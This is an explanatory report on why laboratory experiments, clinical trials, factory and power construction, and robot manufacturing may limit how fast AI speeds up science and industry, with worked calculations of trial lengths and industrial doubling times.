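If AI speeds up thinking more than laboratory work, untested ideas should start to pile up. Codreanu and colleagues looked for such a backlog in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, reported in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). The research came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group.

Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues found that the backlog had shrunk for about 25%. Only some of the later stages are laboratory work. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and that the share was closer to a third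 in the physical sciences and engineering.

The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users of AI. The answers are the scientists' own impressions, and the survey cannot show that AI caused the backlogs. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if ideas had become easier to produce but experiments had not become easier to run.

Checking the AI's output also takes time. The scientists said that AI saved them about seven hours a week on average, but 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. To check a prediction about a protein, biologists usually have to make the protein.

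A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow even as its discoveries speed up. A laboratory might think of ten ideas a month, test them all and find that one works. Suppose AI then raises the number of ideas to 100 a month and helps researchers pick the best ten to test, of which two work. The backlog now grows by 90 ideas a month, but the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries. If the AI cannot pick better ideas than people did, the backlog still grows by 90 a month, but the laboratory makes no more discoveries than before.

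The survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led it, told Gamble that many seemed worth considering and that he expected AI to help rank them. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Such projects may succeed more often, but researchers may learn less from them.

Automated laboratories have backlogs too. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers used an AI system to produce 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids. Robots did much of the work, but people still handled some physical tasks.

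### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben calls this change a "scarcity inversion". Scientific institutions developed around a shortage of expert time. If AI ends that shortage, he expects four other things to limit progress: choosing which questions to pursue, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and having an institution that can take responsibility for decisions.

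He concedes that capable AI should make choosing and checking easier too, but argues that it cannot supply a missing measurement or the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

The reply shows that some measurements will always be necessary, but not how many. DeBardeleben's argument is stronger for the near future, when AI can already produce ideas in bulk but still has trouble telling which are good. He cites a test in which AI systems ranked hypotheses from published papers. The best method did better than asking a language model to judge them, but was still far from reliable.

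Ranking ideas one at a time can also hide a mistake they share. A laboratory might test the 50 most promising drugs for a disease and learn little if all of them attack the same wrong target. DeBardeleben therefore suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the main assumption. This could prevent years of work in the wrong direction, though it may look inefficient.

Access to the physical world depends partly on money. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated facilities. More carts and incubators would let researchers test more of the ideas in their queues. DeBardeleben says this works best where researchers can standardise their samples, methods and instruments. It helps less with work that depends on a large telescope or particle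 accelerator, or on a natural event that happens only once.

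## Medicine: which parts of a clinical trial can be shortened

Medical researchers eventually have to test a treatment on people. Companies and regulators record when these trials begin and end, so medicine offers some of the best evidence on how much of the wait for a new technology is unavoidable.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start by choosing a target, a molecule in the body that they think drives a disease. They look for a compound that acts on it, improve the compound, and test it in cells and animals. This preclinical work takes years and ends when the developer asks a regulator for permission to test the drug in people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to review that request. Three phases of human trials follow. The trial sizes and lengths in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*. The success rates cover 2014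 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Main question | Participants | Length | Drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Are there signs that it works, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Does it benefit patients? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
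| Regulator's decision | Is the evidence good enough? | | | 92% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, so about one drug in 15 that enters human trials reaches the market. The figure was 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Norstella attributes part of the fall to companies using biological markers to abandon weak drugs sooner, which saves money.

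Even the longest trials in the table add up to less than seven years. But IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median time for the whole clinical stage at ten years in 2025. It was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

The wait is even longer when counted from the scientific discovery. *Turning Science into Therapies* (2009) describes a 2008 paper in *Science* by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, who found a typical lag of about 24 years, with a spread of 14 to 44. They stopped counting at a highly cited trial showing that the treatment worked (Hooker, 2008, in *Re*, a mailing-list message), so the figure covers only successful treatments.

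Of 101 very promising discoveries that leading journals published between 1979 and 1983, only five had led to a licensed treatment by 2003, and only one of those was widely used. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* reports that discoveries reached human testing about eight times as fast when at least one author of the original paper worked in industry. Companies may have joined the projects that were already closest to a product. But if their involvement caused any of the difference, some of the delay came from a lack of money or attention, which more researchers could help with.

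### Waiting for heart attacks

Much of a large trial's length comes from counting events. Imagine a Phase 3 trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks, in which half the patients take the drug and half take a placebo. Each year, 2% of the placebo group have a heart attack. The drug prevents a fifth of these, so 1.6% of the other group have one. The two groups would differ a little by chance even if the drug did nothing, and a standard formula gives the number of heart attacks the researchers need to see:

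events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln(1 − r))²

Here r is the share of events that the drug prevents. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With r at 0.2, the trial needs about 630 events. Ten thousand patients have about 180 heart attacks a year, 100 in the control group and 80 in the group taking the drug, so researchers have to follow them for three and a half years.

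With 20,000 patients, the wait falls to 21 months. With a million, it would fall to less than two weeks, but this calculation is valid only if the drug works fully from the first day. Two weeks would be too short to detect the benefit of a drug that slowly clears arteries, or a side effect that takes a year to appear. For a rare disease, there may not be enough patients in the world to double the size of the trial.

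Better analysis cannot make heart attacks happen sooner once the trial is running, but researchers could shorten the trial by enrolling patients at higher risk. If 4% of these patients would have a heart attack each year without treatment, a trial of 10,000 of them could finish in 21 months. The result would apply mainly to high-risk patients, and doctors would learn less about everyone else.

### What faster drug design saves

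AI has so far saved the most time in the work done before human trials begin. Companies say this work used to take them five to seven years and now takes less than two, according to Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five years of preclinical work and seven of trials and review. Cutting the preclinical work to one and a half years shortens the total to 8.5 years, making development 1.4 times as fast. If the clinical stage instead takes ten years, the median IQVIA reports, the same cut shortens the total from 15 years to 11.5.

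Vert also expects faster discovery to produce more candidates than trials can handle, since researchers already have trouble finding enough patients. This would create the same kind of backlog of untested ideas described earlier, but the tests are much more expensive.

Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* points out that developers can change the dose or the choice of patients during the trials, but not the molecule. If the molecule is faulty, they have to go back to the preclinical stage, whereas a battery engineer who finds a fault can change the recipe and test it again the next week.

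### Would better drugs mean one-year trials?

In the transcript of the February 2026 interview, Amodei says that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then proposes a year, as a supposition, but Teslo attributes to Amodei the prediction that trials will take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Later in the interview, Amodei argues that regulators designed their procedures for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and that drugs with clear benefits might not need all of those procedures.

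Teslo objects to the reasoning, regardless of who gave the figure. She argues that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. A developer who is almost certain that a drug works still has to recruit patients and wait for the outcome.

Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rats lose bone after their ovaries are removed, much as women do after menopause, and tests in these rats predict unusually well which drugs will work. Nearly 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are infrequent and hard to predict. A trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

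This is strong evidence that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial. But a "better" drug can also be one with a larger effect, and that does shorten the trial, by the formula above:

| Share of heart attacks prevented | Events needed | Wait with 10,000 patients | Wait with 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 42 months | 21 months |
| 30% | 247 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 40% | 120 | 9 months | 5 months |
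| 50% | 65 | 5 months | 3 months |

To show that a drug works, a trial needs about a tenth as many heart attacks if the drug prevents half of them as it does if the drug prevents a fifth. So Amodei's optimism makes sense if AI finds drugs with much larger effects, and Teslo's objection holds if AI only gets better at predicting which drugs with modest effects will work. Large effects are harder to achieve where good treatments already exist, because a new drug usually has to improve on them. However well a drug works, researchers also have to look for rare harms. To be 95% sure that a side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000, they have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case.

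A higher success rate can also get a treatment to patients sooner, even if each trial takes as long as before. Suppose researchers try one drug after another in two-year Phase 2 trials. At a 28% success rate, they need 3.6 attempts on average, or about seven years. If AI doubled the rate to 56%, they would need 1.8 attempts on average, or less than four years. The gain is smaller if several companies test different drugs at the same time.

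Teslo adds that AI needs human data to make such predictions. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from lab-grown cells and animals, which are imperfect predictors of how people respond. Small early trials could provide better data, but then the AI can improve only as fast as those trials produce results.

### Earlier markers and early stopping

Researchers can avoid some of the wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that changes sooner than patients' health and reliably predicts it. Bone density, for example, can be measured in place of fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on such markers, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research money, which the study attributed to the shorter route to market.

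Researchers first have to show that the marker predicts the outcome by following patients until the outcome occurs. For an established disease, earlier trials may already have shown this. Even so, bone density took 12 years to get through the qualification process for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory pathway, rather than the science. AI could analyse pooled data quickly, but the companies that own the data would have to share it.

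A marker can also mislead. The Alzheimer's drugs showed that clearing a protein from the brain does not necessarily help the patient much. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes to skip all the usual tests of whether a drug works. It warns that this could shift the unresolved risk onto patients.

An adaptive trial can save time without relying on a marker. Its designers set rules in advance for changing the trial as results come in, such as dropping a dose that does not work or stopping early. Suppose the designers of the heart trial expect the drug to prevent 20% of heart attacks and plan for 630 events, with one check at 315. If the drug prevents 40%, the 315th event will occur after about two years, and the difference will very probably be clear enough to stop. If it prevents only 20%, the trial usually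 has to continue. Teslo accepts that overwhelming results can end a trial early but does not consider this a general solution. Stopping early also leaves researchers with less evidence about long-term harms.

### Waiting that the body does not require

For much of the clinical stage, no patient is taking the drug. Between trials, companies decide whether to continue, find money and staff, and prepare the next trial. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that these gaps typically added 17 months to a programme in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in 2025.

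Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If a drug goes through three trials that each take this long to fill, enrolment takes up about four of the ten years and the gaps take up more than a year and a half. Eliminating the gaps and halving enrolment time would then cut the ten years to a little over six, at best.

Faster enrolment would often shorten a trial by less than the enrolment time saved, because the people who join first are already taking the drug while researchers look for the rest. In the heart trial, which ends at 630 events, the average patient joins halfway through enrolment. Enrolling everyone in eight months instead of 16 would therefore bring the result forward by only about four months.

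Finding patients is hard partly because some diseases are rare, but hospitals and companies also make it harder than it has to be. *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (2026) finds that the median number of outcomes a trial measures rose from three in 2004 to seven in 2025, while the median number of primary outcomes, which decide whether a trial succeeds, stayed at one. The additional measurements may be useful, but they give clinics more work.

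Regulators can save time as well. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has received notice, while American trials also need FDA review. Teslo reports that Australian clinics start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones, though this estimate comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

AI can already draft applications, suggest clinics and match patients to trials. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor interviewed in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fears it will be confined to easy tasks like these. He doubts it will help much with the larger job of negotiating with hundreds or thousands of clinics, enrolling patients and monitoring the data. Much of that job is communication and paperwork, which AI agents may come to do well, but the clinics would still have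 to agree and their staff would still have to see the patients.

### How AI-designed drugs have fared in patients

The best pooled results so far come from small drug companies. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75% of their AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three-year window, a substantially higher rate than for similar companies' other drugs. The AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others in Phase 2, and too few had reached the end of Phase 3 to compare.

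The sample is small, and companies that use AI may differ from the rest in other ways. But the pattern makes sense, because Phase 1 mostly tests safety, which depends heavily on the design of the molecule, while Phase 2 also tests whether the target matters to the disease. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* uses her comparison to explain that AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials are keys that fit the wrong lock perfectly well.

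If a 75% success rate in Phase 1 replaced the 47% in the table and nothing else changed, 10.6% of drugs would reach the market instead of 6.7%, though no single trial would be faster. Phase 2 has more room for improvement because more drugs fail there. David Shaywitz writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that he and his co-authors modelled similar improvements at different points in drug development and found that success around Phase 2 mattered most. Much AI work focuses on earlier steps, where data are plentiful. Their paper calls the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

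Earlier advances in biology are a reason for caution. Since the 1950s, biologists have learned to read genomes, engineer proteins and test huge numbers of compounds by machine. Yet Teslo notes in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* that the cost of bringing a drug to market, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years over that period.

No drug that its makers call AI-discovered had reached the market by 2026, but companies don't use the label consistently. A psoriasis pill that was awaiting an FDA decision in November came partly from the company Schrödinger's software, which combines simulations of molecular physics with machine learning. Schrödinger's chief executive says people did not hear about it because the company was not calling it AI. Isomorphic Labs, the Google DeepMind spin-off that grew out of AlphaFold, had not yet tested a drug in a person when it raised $5 billion that month.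 Its head, Demis Hassabis, had said in January that he expected human trials to begin by the end of the year.

This record is weak evidence about the newest AI, because a drug that finished Phase 2 in 2026 was probably designed several years earlier by chemists and software, with much weaker models. Likewise, nobody will know for years how well the drugs that AI designs today work in patients.

### Twelve years to eight

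Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to about eight within a decade. He also hopes that 12% of drugs entering human trials will win approval, up from 8%. According to Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic*, he thinks AI could save up to two years in early discovery, which usually takes four. At least half of the four-year saving would therefore have to come from later stages.

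Together, these changes would produce 50% more medicines from the same number of candidates, each four years sooner. This is far less than the century of progress in a decade that Amodei expects. If a drug takes eight years to develop, a decade allows only one full round of development, which leaves researchers two years to use what they learn from the final trial. Many drugs could be developed at the same time, so the decade could still bring many new treatments, but few would build on the results of others.

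Narasimhan argues that biologists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, so AI has much less to learn from than it does in programming. He thinks AI's effect will probably fall between what AI companies forecast and what his own sceptical industry expects. Drug development could speed up far more, he says, if AI could predict a drug's behaviour in people so reliably that regulators required fewer trials. To earn regulators' trust, developers would have to publish predictions and then compare them with the results of full-length trials, so this approach would save little time on the first drugs.

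## How fast factories, power supply and robots can multiply

A new pill can often be made at an existing plant, but a new kind of chip, power station or robot may need its own factory, which in turn needs machines, materials and electricity from other industries. So a design that has passed every test can still take years to reach large numbers of people. Estimates of how much AI could shorten this stage vary widely. Some start from how long people take to build things now, and others from how fast machines could build more machines.

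### How long construction takes now

Chip factories, or fabs, take about two years to build. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The table gives the average times from groundbreaking to production that TrendForce and Chinascope reported.

| Place | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
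| Taiwan | 654 |
| World | 682 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| Mainland China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Companies in all these places install similar machines, which may be why the averages are fairly close. But law and administration also seem to matter. The American average rose from 675 days in the 1990s and 2000s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, cut its average to 642. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* recommends that US local, state and federal governments do more to help companies through the approval process.

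Two years is enough to build a chip factory only if somebody already knows how to make the machines inside it. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass absorb, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in 1986. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. Much of the delay came from the light source, which fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and was far too dim for years. ASML is still the only company that sells these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024.

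Getting electricity to a building can take longer than constructing it. The equipment waits in the next table come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the International Energy Agency's 2026 report on AI, written by a reviewer of the agency's previous AI report. The other figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), the IEA, and *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

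| What a builder needs | Time |
|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| A renewable power plant | 1 to 5 years |
| A gas turbine | 5 years |
| A transmission line in an advanced economy | 4 to 8 years |
| Grid power for a data centre in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |

Much of the five-year wait for a gas turbine is spent in a queue, before manufacturing starts. The IEA (2026) reports that orders rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are wary of building factories that they may not need later. A better factory design would not remove that worry, but a customer could by guaranteeing orders, as governments did for vaccine makers in 2020.

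### The fastest data centres

The AI company xAI says it got its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, running with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days in 2024. It moved into an empty factory. CSIS notes that xAI rented mobile gas-fired generators because the wait for grid power was long.

Shortcuts like these depend on spare buildings and equipment, and they get harder as more companies try them. American developers account for most of the 70 gigawatts (GW) of on-site power proposed for data centres worldwide, but *The IEA Weighs in* puts the amount under construction at only 5.6 GW. A site that relies on its own gas plant also has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, according to the IEA, because AI computing draws power unevenly and must not stop when a generator fails.

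The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double their use in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment are limiting data centres' growth. The IEA expects these shortages to last for years, and its forecast would be higher without them. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more capacity than the grids can support.

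The 93 large AI sites that the International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks increased their capacity tenfold in two years, to 17 GW, doubling about every seven months. They could grow this fast because they started small and could draw on chips, workers and power equipment from the rest of the economy. Global electricity demand grew by only 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), and at that rate it would take 23 years to double.

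### What a country at war can build

American industry expanded in a similar way during the Second World War. It produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output rose sixteenfold in four years, an average of one doubling a year, although most of the growth came in the first three. Production of machine tools, which cut metal parts for other machines, rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942.

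Shipyards also learned to work much faster. The first Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, took about eight months to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. One yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but workers had assembled large sections beforehand. New factories still took time to reach full production. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and did not reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944.

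Total manufacturing output only a little more than doubled between 1939 and 1944. Weapons production could grow much faster because the government moved workers, metal and factories over from other uses, and carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. The country had also entered the war with millions of unemployed people. It is therefore possible to double output of one product every year, at least for a few years, but there is no precedent for doubling the output of industry as a whole that quickly.

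### The industrial explosion in three stages

In an industrial explosion, robots and factories would build more robots and factories, so physical production would grow faster and faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, predicts that one would begin some time after an intelligence explosion and move more slowly. Data on physical tasks are costly to collect. Robots also take longer to copy than software: a company that has trained one AI system can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of copies of a perfect robot.

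In the first stage, people do the physical work with guidance from AI. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them step by step and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that better individual work could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output about tenfold, rounded down from twelve.

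The estimate is generous because the most productive firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and advice alone can't give other firms those machines. Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double the output of a steel furnace that already runs day and night.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A whole network of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce itself by making the parts, the machines that make the parts, and everything else in the network. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things on an atomic scale.

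### Two estimates of the doubling time

How soon the second stage begins depends on the doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots and other machines to double. Forethought estimates it in two ways, assuming today's machinery but plentiful AI to control it.

The first method compares the value factories add in a year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought prints both figures as billions rather than trillions, but the ratio is the same.) If all that added value were new factories and machines, manufacturers would reproduce their entire stock in about 2.1 years.

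This simple division leaves out two things. New machines can start making more machines before the two years are up, which speeds growth, but they first have to be built and installed, which slows it. A formula that covers both is

r = a × e^(−rL)

where r is the growth rate, a is the value of new capital that each dollar of capital produces in a year, and L is the construction time in years. The doubling time is ln(2)/r. At the American ratio, a is 0.48. The last column shows what would happen if factories became ten times as productive.

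| Construction time | Doubling time at today's ratio | Doubling time at ten times the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 2 months |
| 1 year | 24 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 30 months | 10 months |

Forethought argues that superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and concludes that it would be about a year or less. But the accounts behind the estimate include food, medicine and clothing, and a bakery cannot switch to making machine tools. The accounts also leave out mines, power stations and railways, which would have to grow too.

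The second method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock would work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes it would also be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought then corrects this estimate for the cost of new factories. The $100,000 price is based on the assumption that the maker spreads the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years of production. For the number of robots to double in one year, the maker has to recover the cost of a new set of factories from one year's production, so the factory's share of each robot's price rises tenfold. The payback time and the doubling time then match at about 13 months if that share is $20,000 today, or about 19 months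 if it is $50,000. Fast construction also costs extra, and a five-month doubling would require building new factories within weeks.

These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Its main text puts the first doublings at about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

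The time a robot takes to earn back its price is a better guide to how much people will invest than to how fast robots can be built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that investors would not wait for the earnings from existing robots to fund new ones, because such high returns would attract money from elsewhere. The limit would then be how fast robots could be made. High wages also make a robot's work more valuable, but wages for that work would probably fall as robots became common.

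The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Kellogg Insight's *The Robots Are Not Coming* reports that robots make up a small share of investment and are almost absent outside manufacturing. These robots mostly repeat programmed motions, so their past growth is weak evidence about demand for a robot that could do any manual job. But the industry would still have to grow six times as fast as it has to double the number of robots in one year.

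### A calculation from 402 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tried to include the mines and power stations. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment each one holds. In simplified form, the calculation is

x = Ax + gBx

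Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, Ax is what they use up in production, Bx is the equipment and buildings they need, and g is the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together. For example, an economy with a single industry might use up half its output in production and need 70 cents of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. If it reinvests the other half of its output, g is 0.5/0.7, or about 71% a year, and the economy doubles in just under 12 months.

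Using the real tables, with robots in place of workers, Binder finds that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

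This is better evidence than Forethought's two estimates because it includes the suppliers. It also assumes no new technology. But the result is a maximum for an economy that already has the right mix of machines and robots, and reaching that mix takes time. In a separate model of the transition, Binder finds that total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. As in the war, the new sector grows much faster than the economy as a whole, with robot production rising from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

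### From one doubling to a thousandfold

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it takes about ten years if each doubling takes a year. Forethought expects growth to accelerate, because products tend to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. It reasons that if robots cost half as much, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

It estimates that this would happen after every one to five doublings. Lithium-ion cells would fit in the middle of that range, because their cost fell by 25% with each doubling of production and so halved every 2.4 doublings. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and the tenth takes six and a half weeks. All ten take about 5.4 years. They would take about two years if the growth rate doubled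 after every doubling, and seven and a half if it doubled after every five.

The rule cannot hold for long, because the times it predicts (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 years and so on) add up to no more than six years, by which point there would be infinitely many robots. Forethought expects energy to set the limit. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered humanoid robots as efficient as human bodies, there could be about 100 trillion of them, a billion times the roughly 100,000 that companies had made by 2025. By the time there were that many, the doubling time would have fallen to about nine hours.

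Long before that, construction time would matter more than cost. Halving the cost of a robot does not necessarily halve the time it takes to build the robot or its factory. As the earlier table shows, if a factory takes a year to build, making factories ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only from 24 months to six. To reach doublings of days or weeks, engineers would have to shorten every step, including the months a chip spends in a fab.

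Energy supply also limits the growth of AI chips, but that limit is far off. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that AI chips could use a share of the world's electricity about 100 times larger than today's, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much power, or about 18 doublings. The shortage of transformers and grid connections therefore has little to do with how much energy exists.

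### Materials, suppliers and hands

Raw materials would not stop the first few doublings. A humanoid robot weighs about 60 kilograms, so a thousandfold increase from 100,000 robots would take six million tonnes of material, while the world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. The next thousandfold increase would take six billion tonnes, more than three years of steel production, not counting the factories.

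Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Delays in opening mines could still slow growth. New mines have taken about 16 years on average from discovery to production, although most of that time goes on exploration, studies, permits and finance. Robots and faster decisions could shorten all of these steps, and existing mines can expand sooner than new ones can open.

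Specialised suppliers are a more immediate problem. A robot needs motors, gears, bearings, sensors, chips and batteries, and the scarcest part limits how many robots a factory can finish. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot. Binder's tables cannot show such shortages because they treat all chipmaking machinery as one industry, grouping ASML's machines with far simpler ones. Engineers can often design around a scarce part, and AI would help them do it faster. No known alternative to EUV makes equally advanced chips as cheaply, but many robots could use older chips.

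A solar-powered factory also cannot copy itself faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make more panels, as a reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*. Today's silicon panels take very roughly a year to collect that much. Thinner panels would need less time, and other power sources could get around the limit at first. Sunlight can support faster growth than current panels allow, since duckweed, a small floating plant, runs on it and can double in about two days.

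All these estimates also assume that robots can do the work. Binder thinks control has held them back more than hardware has. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees can weld and farm with a simple split hook. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble boxes.

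These examples show that a simple, well-controlled hand can do skilled work, but not that it can work quickly. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not go. If Forethought's $100,000 robot worked around the clock at half a person's speed, it would produce $60,000 worth of work a year and take 20 months to earn back its price, instead of five.

Physical skills have often been harder for computers than abstract reasoning, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this pattern to an economic model with one cognitive task and one physical task. In its numerical example, the physical task needs ten million times as much computing power as the cognitive one. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. Growth stays limited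 between those two points because the economy needs both tasks.

Nobody has measured the ten-million-fold gap, and the model assumes a low growth rate for computing power. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as the stock of chips for running AI models recently has, the same model would give delays of 2.5 years and 20 years. The delay between clever software and capable robots could therefore be long, but this model cannot show how long.

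Binder replies that growth could continue for some time before the few tasks that only people can do held it back. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to those tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people can learn new jobs, for example that a former accountant can learn to repair pumps, though AI could guide them.

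### Molecular manufacturing

The proposed way to make factories multiply faster is to make them tiny. Small machines have more surface area for their weight, so they can take in material faster relative to their size, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined an assembler, a molecular machine that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded exactly where a designer wanted. If each assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, one would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours.

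Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a molecular assembler could not work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them, and the fingers would not all fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler answered in 2003 that his design had no such fingers. Cells already build molecules precisely with enzymes and with ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins.

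In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published that December, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make things like steel or silicon chips. He added that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the desired way. Drexler said his machines would work without water, more like a factory with conveyor belts, and that careful positioning could control the reactions.

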